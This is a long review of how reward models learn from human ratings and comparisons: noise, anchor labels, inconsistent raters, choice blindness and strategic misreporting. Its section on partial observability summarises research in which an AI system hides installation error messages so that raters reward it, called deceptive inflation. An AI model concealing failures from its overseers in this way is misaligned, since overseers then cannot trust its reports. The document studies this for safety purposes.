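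Sparse data makes the problem worse. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models using over 1.7 million comparisons, with more than 26,000 per model on average. But in reward-model training, each reply typically appears in only one comparison. A single choice gives almost no information about noise, so the reward model has to predict scores from features that replies share.

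Sun and colleagues argue that losing the scale often does no harm. If the goal is to generate several replies and pick the best, any reward model that ranks them correctly will do. Doubling or cubing every true value, for example, doesn't change which reply scores highest. They therefore propose order consistency, meaning agreement with the true ranking, as the goal of reward modelling.

That argument covers picking a winner, but RLHF usually also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the best result under such a penalty, each reply's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward / penalty strength), a formula given in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). If two replies start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the better reply 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 2 makes it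 7.4 times as likely. A developer can adjust the penalty strength to undo a doubling of every reward gap, but not a distortion that stretches some gaps more than others.

### Which format needs less data

Ji and colleagues analyzed ratings and comparisons mathematically, with a model in which ratings may have a distorted scale and heavy-tailed noise. They first assumed that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and contain no bias. If the data cover the options that the best policy would choose, the expected loss from comparisons shrinks as 1/√n, without the slower learning or permanent loss that can occur with ratings in their model. Under these assumptions, comparisons work better than ratings when the bias in ratings is extreme.

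The guarantee for comparisons also includes a constant that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of options. For 100 options with values between 0 and 1, this constant exceeds 22,000. The faster rate is therefore informative mainly for very large datasets.

Ji and colleagues then gave comparisons the same bias as ratings, so that a rater compares the distorted values instead of the true ones. They considered a single situation with two options, equal numbers of ratings for each, distorted values between 0 and 1, and ordinary additive noise with variance σ². They state that the number of ratings needed is always less than 0.25σ² times the number of comparisons needed. Ratings would then need less data whenever σ² is 4 or less, so comparisons have no provable advantage.

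The constant in this result looks too favourable to ratings. For two close options with Gaussian rating noise, a direct calculation shows that one comparison provides as much evidence as about σ² ratings, so the break-even variance is near 1. The Bradley-Terry model has built-in noise with a variance of about 1.64 for each option. If ratings have the same variance, about 1.6 of them provide as much evidence as one comparison. But a comparison requires reading two answers, so ratings provide slightly more evidence per answer read, and the main conclusion still holds.

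Ratings have the same small advantage in the running example. A wins a majority of nine comparisons 88% of the time, and it has the higher average 92% of the time when each answer is rated nine times. The rater reads eighteen answers either way, but a comparison records only which felt value was higher, not by how much.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the advantage of comparisons in their first result comes largely from assuming that comparisons are unbiased. Since methods based on comparisons have worked well in practice, they infer that human comparisons probably do contain less bias and noise. This is plausible, and they cite studies in which people chose accurately among a few options. But the methods could have worked well for other reasons, such as better models or more data, so their success is weak evidence about how people judge.

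### Ties and degrees of preference

A graded comparison recovers some of the discarded information by letting people answer "slightly better" or "about the same". Developers don't always use these answers. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four degrees of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and threw away the rest.

Liu and colleagues propose turning each answer into a label between 0 and 1 and training on it directly. "Better" counts as 1, "same" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0. They require the average label to equal the share of the population that prefers the first reply. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first reply, 60% of raters could answer "better" and 40% "same". They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first reply.

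They tested the method by training two small reward models on labels simulated from a larger one. On RewardBench, a benchmark separate from the training data, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two possible answers to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% with two to 85.8% with either three or five. Accuracy on data like the training set barely changed.

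The benefit of ties was less consistent. With the number of training examples fixed, making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy on similar data by about one point for both models. On RewardBench, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% but left Llama's almost unchanged. Training only on ties failed, as expected, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every reply the same score.

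The simulation generated labels that met the averaging condition, so it doesn't show whether people's labels would meet it. The label "slightly better" may well cause trouble, because it describes the strength of a preference, while under the proposed guideline, raters estimate agreement. If everyone finds A slightly better than B, 100% of the population prefers A, but the label counts as 75%.

Ties could help separate strength of preference from noise if their meaning were fixed. Suppose two raters both say "same" whenever two felt values are within 10 points. The first, with a gap of 10 and noise of 15, declares a tie 33% of the time, and the second, with a gap of 20 and noise of 30, does so 17% of the time. But if the second rater's threshold is 20 points, that rater again gives each answer at the same rate as the first, so the developer has to learn the threshold from another source.

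### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues provide such thresholds with anchor labels, which record whether a single reply exceeds a low standard and whether it exceeds a high one. In practice, these labels sort replies into bad, normal and good. The table applies anchors at 50 and 80 to the two cases that comparisons cannot distinguish.

| | Mild preference, steady judgement | Strong preference, unsteady judgement |
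|---|---|---|
| True values of A and B | 70 and 60 | 80 and 60 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 15 | 30 |
| Rater picks A over B | 68% | 68% |
| Felt value of A is at least 50 | 91% | 84% |
| Felt value of A is at least 80 | 25% | 50% |

The two anchor probabilities give two equations for the two unknowns, the reply's mean and its noise. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the low and high thresholds. Then

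noise = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low threshold + noise · z₁

In the first column, z₁ is 1.33 and z₂ is −0.67, so the noise is 30/2 = 15 and the mean is 50 + 15 · 1.33 = 70. The thresholds set the units, so if a rater's private standards were twice as far apart, the estimates would change in proportion. Anchors therefore help only when the standards mean the same thing to everyone.

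Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several people or language models had judged each pair. Adding a separate noise estimate to the plain Bradley-Terry model made little difference without anchors but usually improved the results with them. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3, anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.4% to 83.8%. When the training data was MultiPref, they raised it from 71.7% to 80.4%, but the plain model did slightly better on a second benchmark, PPE-P (59.3% against 58.2%). With half of the anchor data, the method still beat nearly all the alternatives.

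The experiment doesn't establish that better identification caused these gains. The anchors came from an existing reward model or from language-model judges, so they added information from those systems about which replies are good. Giving the plain Bradley-Terry model the same labels would have helped separate the two effects. The proof also assumes that anchors and comparisons come from the same felt values. A label computed from another model's score doesn't contain the raters' noise, so the estimated spread may partly measure the reward model's error in predicting that score.

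### Using both kinds of answer

Anchor labels are coarse ratings, so one could ask people for ratings as well as comparisons. SCoRa, a model by Fageot and colleagues, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. A thumbs-up means the real item beat the imaginary one. The model estimates the neutral level along with the items' scores, choosing the values that best fit all the answers and its prior assumptions. Fageot and colleagues prove that there is exactly one best fit, and that raising an item's rating never lowers its score relative to the neutral level.

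Their tests used simulated answers about 100 items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the program chose items at random, mixing the two did not help. All the mixtures approached the true scores at about the same speed, and comparisons alone were slightly faster.

Mixing ratings and comparisons did help when Fageot and colleagues changed the task. They made a few items far better than the rest, gave errors on top items the most weight, and used ratings to decide which items to compare. In one test, each comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings, and the model's input included which of five groups each item belonged to. With the largest budget, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well.

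That budget allows 1,000 ratings of every item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that this is far more than one person could give independently. The gain is therefore more relevant to systems that pool many people's answers, but pooling brings back differences in how people use the scale.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) considers smaller budgets and lets the system choose each question based on earlier answers. The system tries to select the best few items from a pool. After every answer, it estimates how far each selected item might fall below the cutoff and how far each rejected item might rise above it. It then asks for the rating or comparison that most reduces these potential errors per unit of cost. When the budget is nearly spent, it switches to the question most likely to improve the final selection immediately.

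The first version of Goldberger and Rudi's system favoured ratings because they reveal the average quality of the pool, which comparisons cannot. Knowing the average doesn't help to select the best items, so they changed the criterion to give no credit for learning it. The system then mostly asked for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in the first half of the budget, and gradually moved to comparisons between items near the cutoff.

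They tested the adaptive method, which mixes ratings and comparisons, in simulations with 10 to 160 items and enough budget for four ratings per item. They assumed that ratings were correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. Using only ratings produced 1.3 to 16 times as much loss as the adaptive method, with loss measured as the value missing from the final selection. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the adaptive method. Raising the cost of a comparison from two ratings to three increased the loss by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone, but by 43% to 88% for the adaptive method. The adaptive method also beat a fixed plan, which spent half the budget on ratings and then the other half on comparisons, in 22 of 24 settings and by up to 29%.

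The poor performance of ratings depends partly on the assumption that they are less accurate than comparisons. The method can also perform worse when its assumptions about accuracy are wrong. When ratings were actually correct 85% of the time and comparisons 90%, the loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160 than if the system had used those figures. The system became overconfident about the first items to receive several thumbs-up and started comparing them too early. In most other tests with mistaken assumptions, the loss rose by less than 30%.

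### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Both SCoRa and the adaptive method assume that ratings and comparisons reflect the same true value. Tripathi and colleagues cite work by Bansal, Dang and Grover that found inconsistencies between the preferences implied by ratings and by rankings, for both human and AI annotators. By contrast, Goldberger and Rudi cite a study by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in which a single value for each item fitted human data well, provided that the two formats had different amounts of noise.

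Ratings and comparisons can occasionally conflict even if both reflect a single value. In the running example, if a rater scores A and B once each and also compares them once, with independent noise each time, the ratings and the comparison disagree 43% of the time. With 25 ratings of each answer and 25 comparisons, the average rating and the majority choice should disagree less than 4% of the time. A conflict that persists after that many ratings and comparisons would suggest that at least one format has a bias of its own.

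Conflicting comparisons also call for caution. Tripathi and colleagues found that two Llama models used as judges preferred one reply to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third, in 10.8% and 7.6% of samples. Independent noise around fixed true values would produce such cycles about 9.5% of the time, so cycles at these rates are weak evidence against each reply having a fixed value.

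A persistent conflict between ratings and comparisons would be a problem for any system that combines them. Suppose ratings put A 10 points ahead of B, while comparisons put B 5 points ahead because B's confident tone stands out when the two are side by side. A system that weights the formats equally puts A ahead by 2.5 points, but one with many more comparisons than ratings puts B ahead, so the ranking depends on how the developer split the budget between formats. The developer could detect the conflict by estimating separate scores from each format before combining them, but would still need evidence from outside the answers to decide which format to trust.

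## Honest answers that do not report a settled preference

If someone's ratings and choices keep conflicting, one format may be biased, or there may be no single value behind the answers. The rating equation assumes that each option already has a value for the rater and that the rater knows enough to report it. These assumptions can fail for a truthful rater who has no opinion, forms one on the spot, understands the question differently from the developer, or sees too little to judge.

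### Four ways an honest answer can miss

Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, ICML 2026) traces the idea to Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

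Other people form a judgement, but only when someone asks. In Slovic's 1995 account of constructed preferences, they build it from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic described in 1971. People choose A over B, but give B the higher number when they rate the two.

A rater can also have a firm view on a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. And a rater who sees only the final report can't mark a system down for an error the report leaves out.

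The table gives hypothetical scores for one reply. Each rater answers the same question three times, then answers again after the question or the information changes.

| Rater | Same question, three times | Change | Scores after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no opinion | 15, 80, 45 | None | 60, 20, 95 |
| Forms an opinion on the spot | 71, 74, 70 | Reword the question | 42, 40, 45 |
| Takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" | 35, 37, 36 | Define it as "informative" | 72, 70, 71 |
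| Doesn't know that the reply cites a fake source | 85, 84, 86 | Reveal the fake | 30, 28, 31 |

Repeating a question exposes only raters with no opinion, and even their scores could instead come from someone with a stable value and a lot of noise. A constructed opinion may also vary under identical wording if different considerations come to mind on different days. Repetition therefore has to be combined with other checks. Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour, and fits the person's related attitudes.

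### What repeated answers show

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% in the 46 comparisons where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% in the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With groups this small, the difference could be chance. People could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal.

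Rates this low don't show that the preferences were missing. If a rater picks the better reply with probability p each time, two independent choices agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The rater in the running example picks A over B 68% of the time and so repeats a choice only 56% of the time, although the true values never change. To repeat a choice 68% of the time, the rater would have to pick one of the replies 80% of the time. Low agreement is better evidence that a rater has no settled preference when one reply is plainly better than the other, because a settled preference should then produce the same choice nearly every time.

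Individuals can also waver while the average stays stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human answers into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the replies labelled the advertising and 0.966 when they didn't. This test wouldn't detect a misunderstanding shared by most raters, because it would appear in both halves.

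People who rate consistently can still disagree with one another. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two replies were, and gave much the same ratings when they later saw a pair again in reverse order. They agreed much less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. The annotators may have understood "similar in meaning" differently, or they may have shared a definition and applied it differently. Because they were rating similarity, the results are only indirect evidence about preferences.

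### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether ratings measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They examined the datasets PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

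Individual raters sometimes give very different scores to the same or equivalent content. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 15, two scores for the same item would differ by 90 or more points only about once in 45,000 pairs.

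The overall percentages are weaker evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores. Gaussian differences exceed one standard deviation 32% of the time, so raters with perfectly settled values would fail the test about as often as the people in PluriHarms did. The rater in the running example would fail it 48% of the time.

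Two PluriHarms prompts ask, in different words, how a security researcher might take an app apart to find its weaknesses. Their average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. About 63% of raters gave the two prompts scores within 15 points of each other, but 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart. If the differences were Gaussian noise with 63% within 15 points, only 7% would exceed 30. For the reactor prompts, the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, which is a bias due to wording.

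The counts also include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved practically identical replies. In the rest, the rater was scoring two different replies. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs were not equivalent, and the researchers expected one prompt in each to score higher. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs differed in the expected direction. The appendix also gives a very different figure for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and doesn't reconcile it with the 19.9%.

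#### Sorting the inconsistencies

Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and sorted them by probable cause. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts such as careless reading, and one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. They classified the "Hello" exchange as a non-attitude because they saw no reason for anyone to have a strong view of it. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, which they classified as a constructed preference because a reader could see the answer as balanced or as evasive.

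This sorting shows how the categories might apply, but not how common each one is. The sample contains only cases that failed the 15-point test, and there is no count of identical exchanges that people scored consistently. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but they used the type of content to decide the category. They also matched exchanges without requiring the earlier conversation to be the same. One person gave a polite response to thanks for "very helpful advice" a score of 100 and later 50, and may have been judging the advice that came before it.

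### Inconsistent and lenient raters

Suppose noise is symmetrical. Steady and erratic raters who judge the same prompts should then have the same average score, apart from chance and differences of opinion unrelated to steadiness. Leaving out the erratic raters would make the overall average more precise without raising or lowering it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a different pattern in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

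inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random groups of prompts that the rater scored

A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with raters' average harm scores, so raters with higher ratios tended to be more lenient. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. If the ratio measures noise, then noisier raters also tend to be more lenient, and averaging everyone's scores makes the prompts look less harmful than the steadier raters judged them.

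The paper also reports that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Its simulation drew panels of five raters and used a score of 50 as the dividing line. Panels of consistent raters reversed the full pool's verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11, but the paper doesn't show how these counts yield 18.6%. It also doesn't give a baseline for keeping a random half of the raters, which would presumably reverse some borderline verdicts too. The paper says that filtering moves the average score by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves of the raters. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

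A deeper problem is that the ratio compares scores for different prompts on a theme, not repeated scores for the same prompt. Strictness can therefore lower it without any change in steadiness. Imagine ten prompts, the worst five of which belong to one theme. A strict rater gives those five 100 and the others 0, for an average of 50. A lenient rater gives 100 only to the worst two and 0 to the rest, for an average of 20. Each would repeat their own scores exactly if asked again. But the strict rater's scores don't vary within the theme, so their ratio is 0, while the lenient rater's is about 1.7. The negative correlation may therefore partly reflect where people draw the line, though it would be strong evidence against symmetrical noise if it held for repeated scores.

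Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call the benefit of filtering an open question. Filtering by this ratio could also remove people with a consistent but lenient view of harm.

### Choice blindness

A person can also fail to notice that a stated preference isn't their own. In the original choice-blindness experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped in the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

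Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, and chose the better reply in each. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected reply and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed only the rejected reply instead, under a heading that identified it as the person's choice.

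Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. In 42 cases, they gave a reason that fitted the reply they had rejected. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in reply for the accuracy of a claim that their original choice didn't contain.

But in 69 cases, the reason fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Another 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either reply. Excluding these, 62% of the reasons given after undetected swaps matched the original choice. This suggests that many people remembered something of what they had liked, and that counting objections understates how many sensed a difference. Language models first sorted the reasons, and Wu reports manual checks of the sorting.

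The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary. Ordinary annotation software doesn't swap the replies, so it would record the original choice. The experiment shows more clearly that a developer who asks raters to justify their choices can't treat a fluent justification as proof of a settled preference. Repeating the comparisons later would test stability more directly, and Wu lists this as future work.

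#### The effect on reward models

In a separate experiment that didn't use the choice-blindness participants' labels, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels at random. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for this model, and 33% for the larger one, which had two billion parameters.

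Simple arithmetic explains most of this difference. If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, a choice probability P becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε) · P

If a rater picks A over B 68% of the time and 30% of the labels are reversed, A wins 57% of the time in the data. A still wins more often, so a well-fitted reward model ranks the two correctly, but the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 0.75 to 0.29. When half the labels are reversed, both options in every pair win equally often.

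Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer looking only at those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

Errors on close comparisons did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model disagreed with the original on 40% of test comparisons, against 23% when Wu reversed the clearest 30%. This matters because people are least consistent about close pairs. However, a rater with no preference would answer those pairs at random and so reverse only about half of them. Reversing them all imitates a systematic bias and probably overstates the harm from raters who have no settled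 opinion.

### Seeing only part of what a system did

A rater with firm preferences can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything an AI system does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an AI system that installs software while a rater reads its log. The system can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the system skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

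Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann choice rule but replace the true value of each option with its expected value given what the rater sees. Suppose a visible error is worth 20 to the rater, a skipped installation 50 and a hidden failure 10. If the rater believes there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, its expected value is

0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 50 = 42

With a beta of 0.076, the rater chooses the silent log over the visible error 84% of the time. If the rater knew that the log hid a failure, the figure would be 32%. A system that treats the choices as judgements of what actually happened learns that hiding errors is good. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 75%.

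Lang and colleagues call this result deceptive inflation. They define it as behaviour that looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour does, and whose value the rater overestimates more. The system need not intend to deceive. In the opposite problem, overjustification, a system gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its behaviour. In their example, the system prints a long log that the rater dislikes, because the rater would otherwise suspect that it had skipped the work.

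They prove that the system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both under fairly general conditions. What happened must fully determine what the rater sees, and the system must maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater. The resulting behaviour must also fall short of the truly best behaviour, which must not look best to the rater. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal either problem, since a rater with the same log and the same beliefs has every reason to give the same answer.

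### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also consider what a system is likely to do next. A short road along a cliff saves time if a car drives well, but a longer road inland is better if the car is unreliable. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose a choice model that includes the rater's beliefs about the system's abilities.

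In one example, a safe move is worth 0 and a risky move leads to a second decision, which is worth 10 if the system gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. A rater who expects the system to get it right 80% of the time values the risky move at 6, while a rater who expects 40% values it at −2. So the first rater chooses the risky move and the second chooses the safe one, even though they want the same outcomes.

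To test whether beliefs affect people's answers, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving safely, a second group a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving clips, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. Of the 259 people who took part, the analysis included 46 per group after attention checks and balancing.

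People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crashes gives the more cautious answers roughly 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study doesn't establish that either video alone changed people's preferences. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and the result may not extend to less certain ones.

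They also ran a simulation in which a system moved across a grid with cliffs, and some of its moves were random. Accurate beliefs usually helped in these simulations. When half of the moves were random, simulated raters who knew this taught the system to reach an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for raters who expected no random moves. But when a tenth of the moves were random, raters who knew this produced a return of only 1.5, against 3.1 for raters who expected none.

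### Whether richer noise models solve the problem

The strongest reply to these problems is that statisticians already have suitable tools. A model can give each rater their own bias and noise level, and each item its own difficulty. It could treat non-attitudes as very noisy answers, wording effects as biases, and different understandings as differences between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these extensions exist, but argue that a single noise model would hide differences that need different remedies.

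The reply works well for people without opinions. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 45, so a system that weights raters by steadiness, as in the video tests, would give this rater a ninth of the influence of someone with a standard deviation of 15. The system doesn't have to distinguish indifference from a real preference with a lot of noise, because each score contains little information in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that a constructed preference can be useful training data. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, the usual choice models can represent that as a weak preference.

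Inconsistency may depend more on the item than on the rater. In PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in the inconsistency ratio as differences between people did. Age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted very little of the variation, so a developer couldn't have used them to identify the inconsistent raters in advance.

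A richer model could also represent the link between leniency and inconsistency by giving erratic raters a negative bias. This answers the objection that noise models can't handle errors in one direction. But, as with video ratings, the scores still don't establish which group is unbiased. The same problem arises with wording. With enough examples, a model can estimate that one phrasing of the reactor request scores 15 points higher than the other, but that doesn't establish which score, if either, is correct. A developer who averages the two is deciding what to count as the true value.

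Learning from raters with limited information requires a better model of what they know. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simple cases with a simulated rater. Standard training failed in all four. Training that accounted for the rater's exact beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the system used the command that hides errors, so the rater's choices couldn't show how much it objected to the command itself. Lang and colleagues also prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided the choices leave no such ambiguity.

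Beliefs about ability create a similar ambiguity. A rater might value the risky move at 6 because they think the system has an 80% chance of gaining 10 rather than losing 10, or because they think it has a 65% chance of gaining 20 rather than losing 20. No number of comparisons between this move and the safe one can distinguish these possibilities. Asking the rater how well they expect the system to perform could distinguish them.

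The extra data don't have to be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify very erratic raters but not to detect small differences in consistency. With 20 repeated comparisons and a true agreement rate of 68%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Rewording some items tests for constructed preferences, while interviews can show how raters understand a word such as "helpful". To find out what raters missed, a developer could show some of them the full record and compare their answers with those of raters who saw only the usual display.

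## Strategic answers and rules that encourage truth-telling

The raters discussed so far have tried to answer honestly, even when they had no opinion or misread the question. But a rater who knows how a system uses ratings can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving a false rating. Suppose three raters want an assistant's level of caution set to 40, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer averages their answers. If all three answer honestly, the setting is 53.3. The third rater can raise it to 63.3, closer to the 70 they want, by reporting 100.

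A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. Averaging is not strategyproof, and one false answer can lead to another. If the first rater responds by reporting 0, the setting falls to 50. No rater can then gain by changing their answer, because the first and third are already at the ends of the scale and the second has the setting they want. The setting is reasonable, but the answers of 0, 50 and 100 suggest far more disagreement than there is.

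### Taking the median

The median of the honest answers is 50, and it stays at 50 if the third rater reports 100. This rater can change the median only by reporting less than 50, which lowers it. Similarly, the first rater can only raise it. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to Moulin and note that the median also resists groups of raters who coordinate their answers.

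The result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the third rater likes 70 best but thinks a half-cautious assistant is worse than a bold one, and so prefers 40 to 50. This rater gains by reporting 0, which moves the median from 50 to 40.

Whether the median or the average gives higher total welfare depends on how quickly raters' dissatisfaction grows with distance from their favourite setting. If each rater loses one point for every point of distance, the median is the best choice, with a total loss of 30 against 33 for the average. If the loss is the square of the distance, the average is better, with a total loss of 467 against 500 for the median. The difference can be larger in a divided group. When 51 raters want 0 and 49 want 100, the median is 0, and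 its total squared loss is almost twice that of the average.

### Why exaggeration looks like a strong preference

A rater who exaggerates by always reporting 100 produces the same data as an honest rater who wants a setting of 100, so we can't use a noise model to tell them apart. Weighting raters by how steady their answers are would even give the exaggerator extra influence.

Exaggeration is just as hard to detect in comparisons. The rater in the running example picks A over B 68% of the time. To promote A, this rater can answer as if the gap in value were three times as large, and pick A 91% of the time. The false answers fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, since an honest rater with a gap that large would also pick A 91% of the time.

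### How one rater can ruin the result

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of misreporting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k raters compares n pairs of replies. A rater's value for a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, and different raters have different weights. To misreport, a rater chooses false weights and answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for someone with those weights. The developer wants the highest average value across raters, while each rater wants the system to do what they value most.

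Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. A balanced reply scores 1/2 on both features, and a detailed reply scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. With honest answers, the balanced reply wins by a total of 1 to 3/4. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the balanced reply's apparent value to them falls to 0. The detailed reply then wins by 3/4 to 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the worst-off rater has the same weakness, because a rater can pretend to be badly off.

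A rater can do more damage by claiming to want a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters each value a correct answer at 10 points, and an eleventh wants the chatbot to mention a certain brand. One reply is correct. The other is wrong and full of emoji, but it alludes faintly to the brand. The allusion is worth 0.01 points to the eleventh rater, and nobody cares about the emoji. If the eleventh rater claims to value the emoji at just over 100 points, the second reply has the higher reported total, so the system picks a reply with a real total of 0.01 instead of 100.

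This case depends on how strong a preference a rater may claim. Kleine Buening and colleagues cap every rater's weights at the same size. In the example, the dishonest rater claims the maximum, while each honest rater cares only a tenth as much. If the honest raters cared nearly as much as the cap allows, one liar could not outvote ten of them.

### What every strategyproof method can lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. This minimum loss is two thirds with three raters and 90% with ten, and more data doesn't lower it.

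The proof treats feedback as votes. Suppose each reply has a feature of its own, so that raters can rank the replies in any order. Suppose also that every rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof way of learning from these raters is then also a strategyproof voting rule. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, such a rule either has at most two possible outcomes or is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

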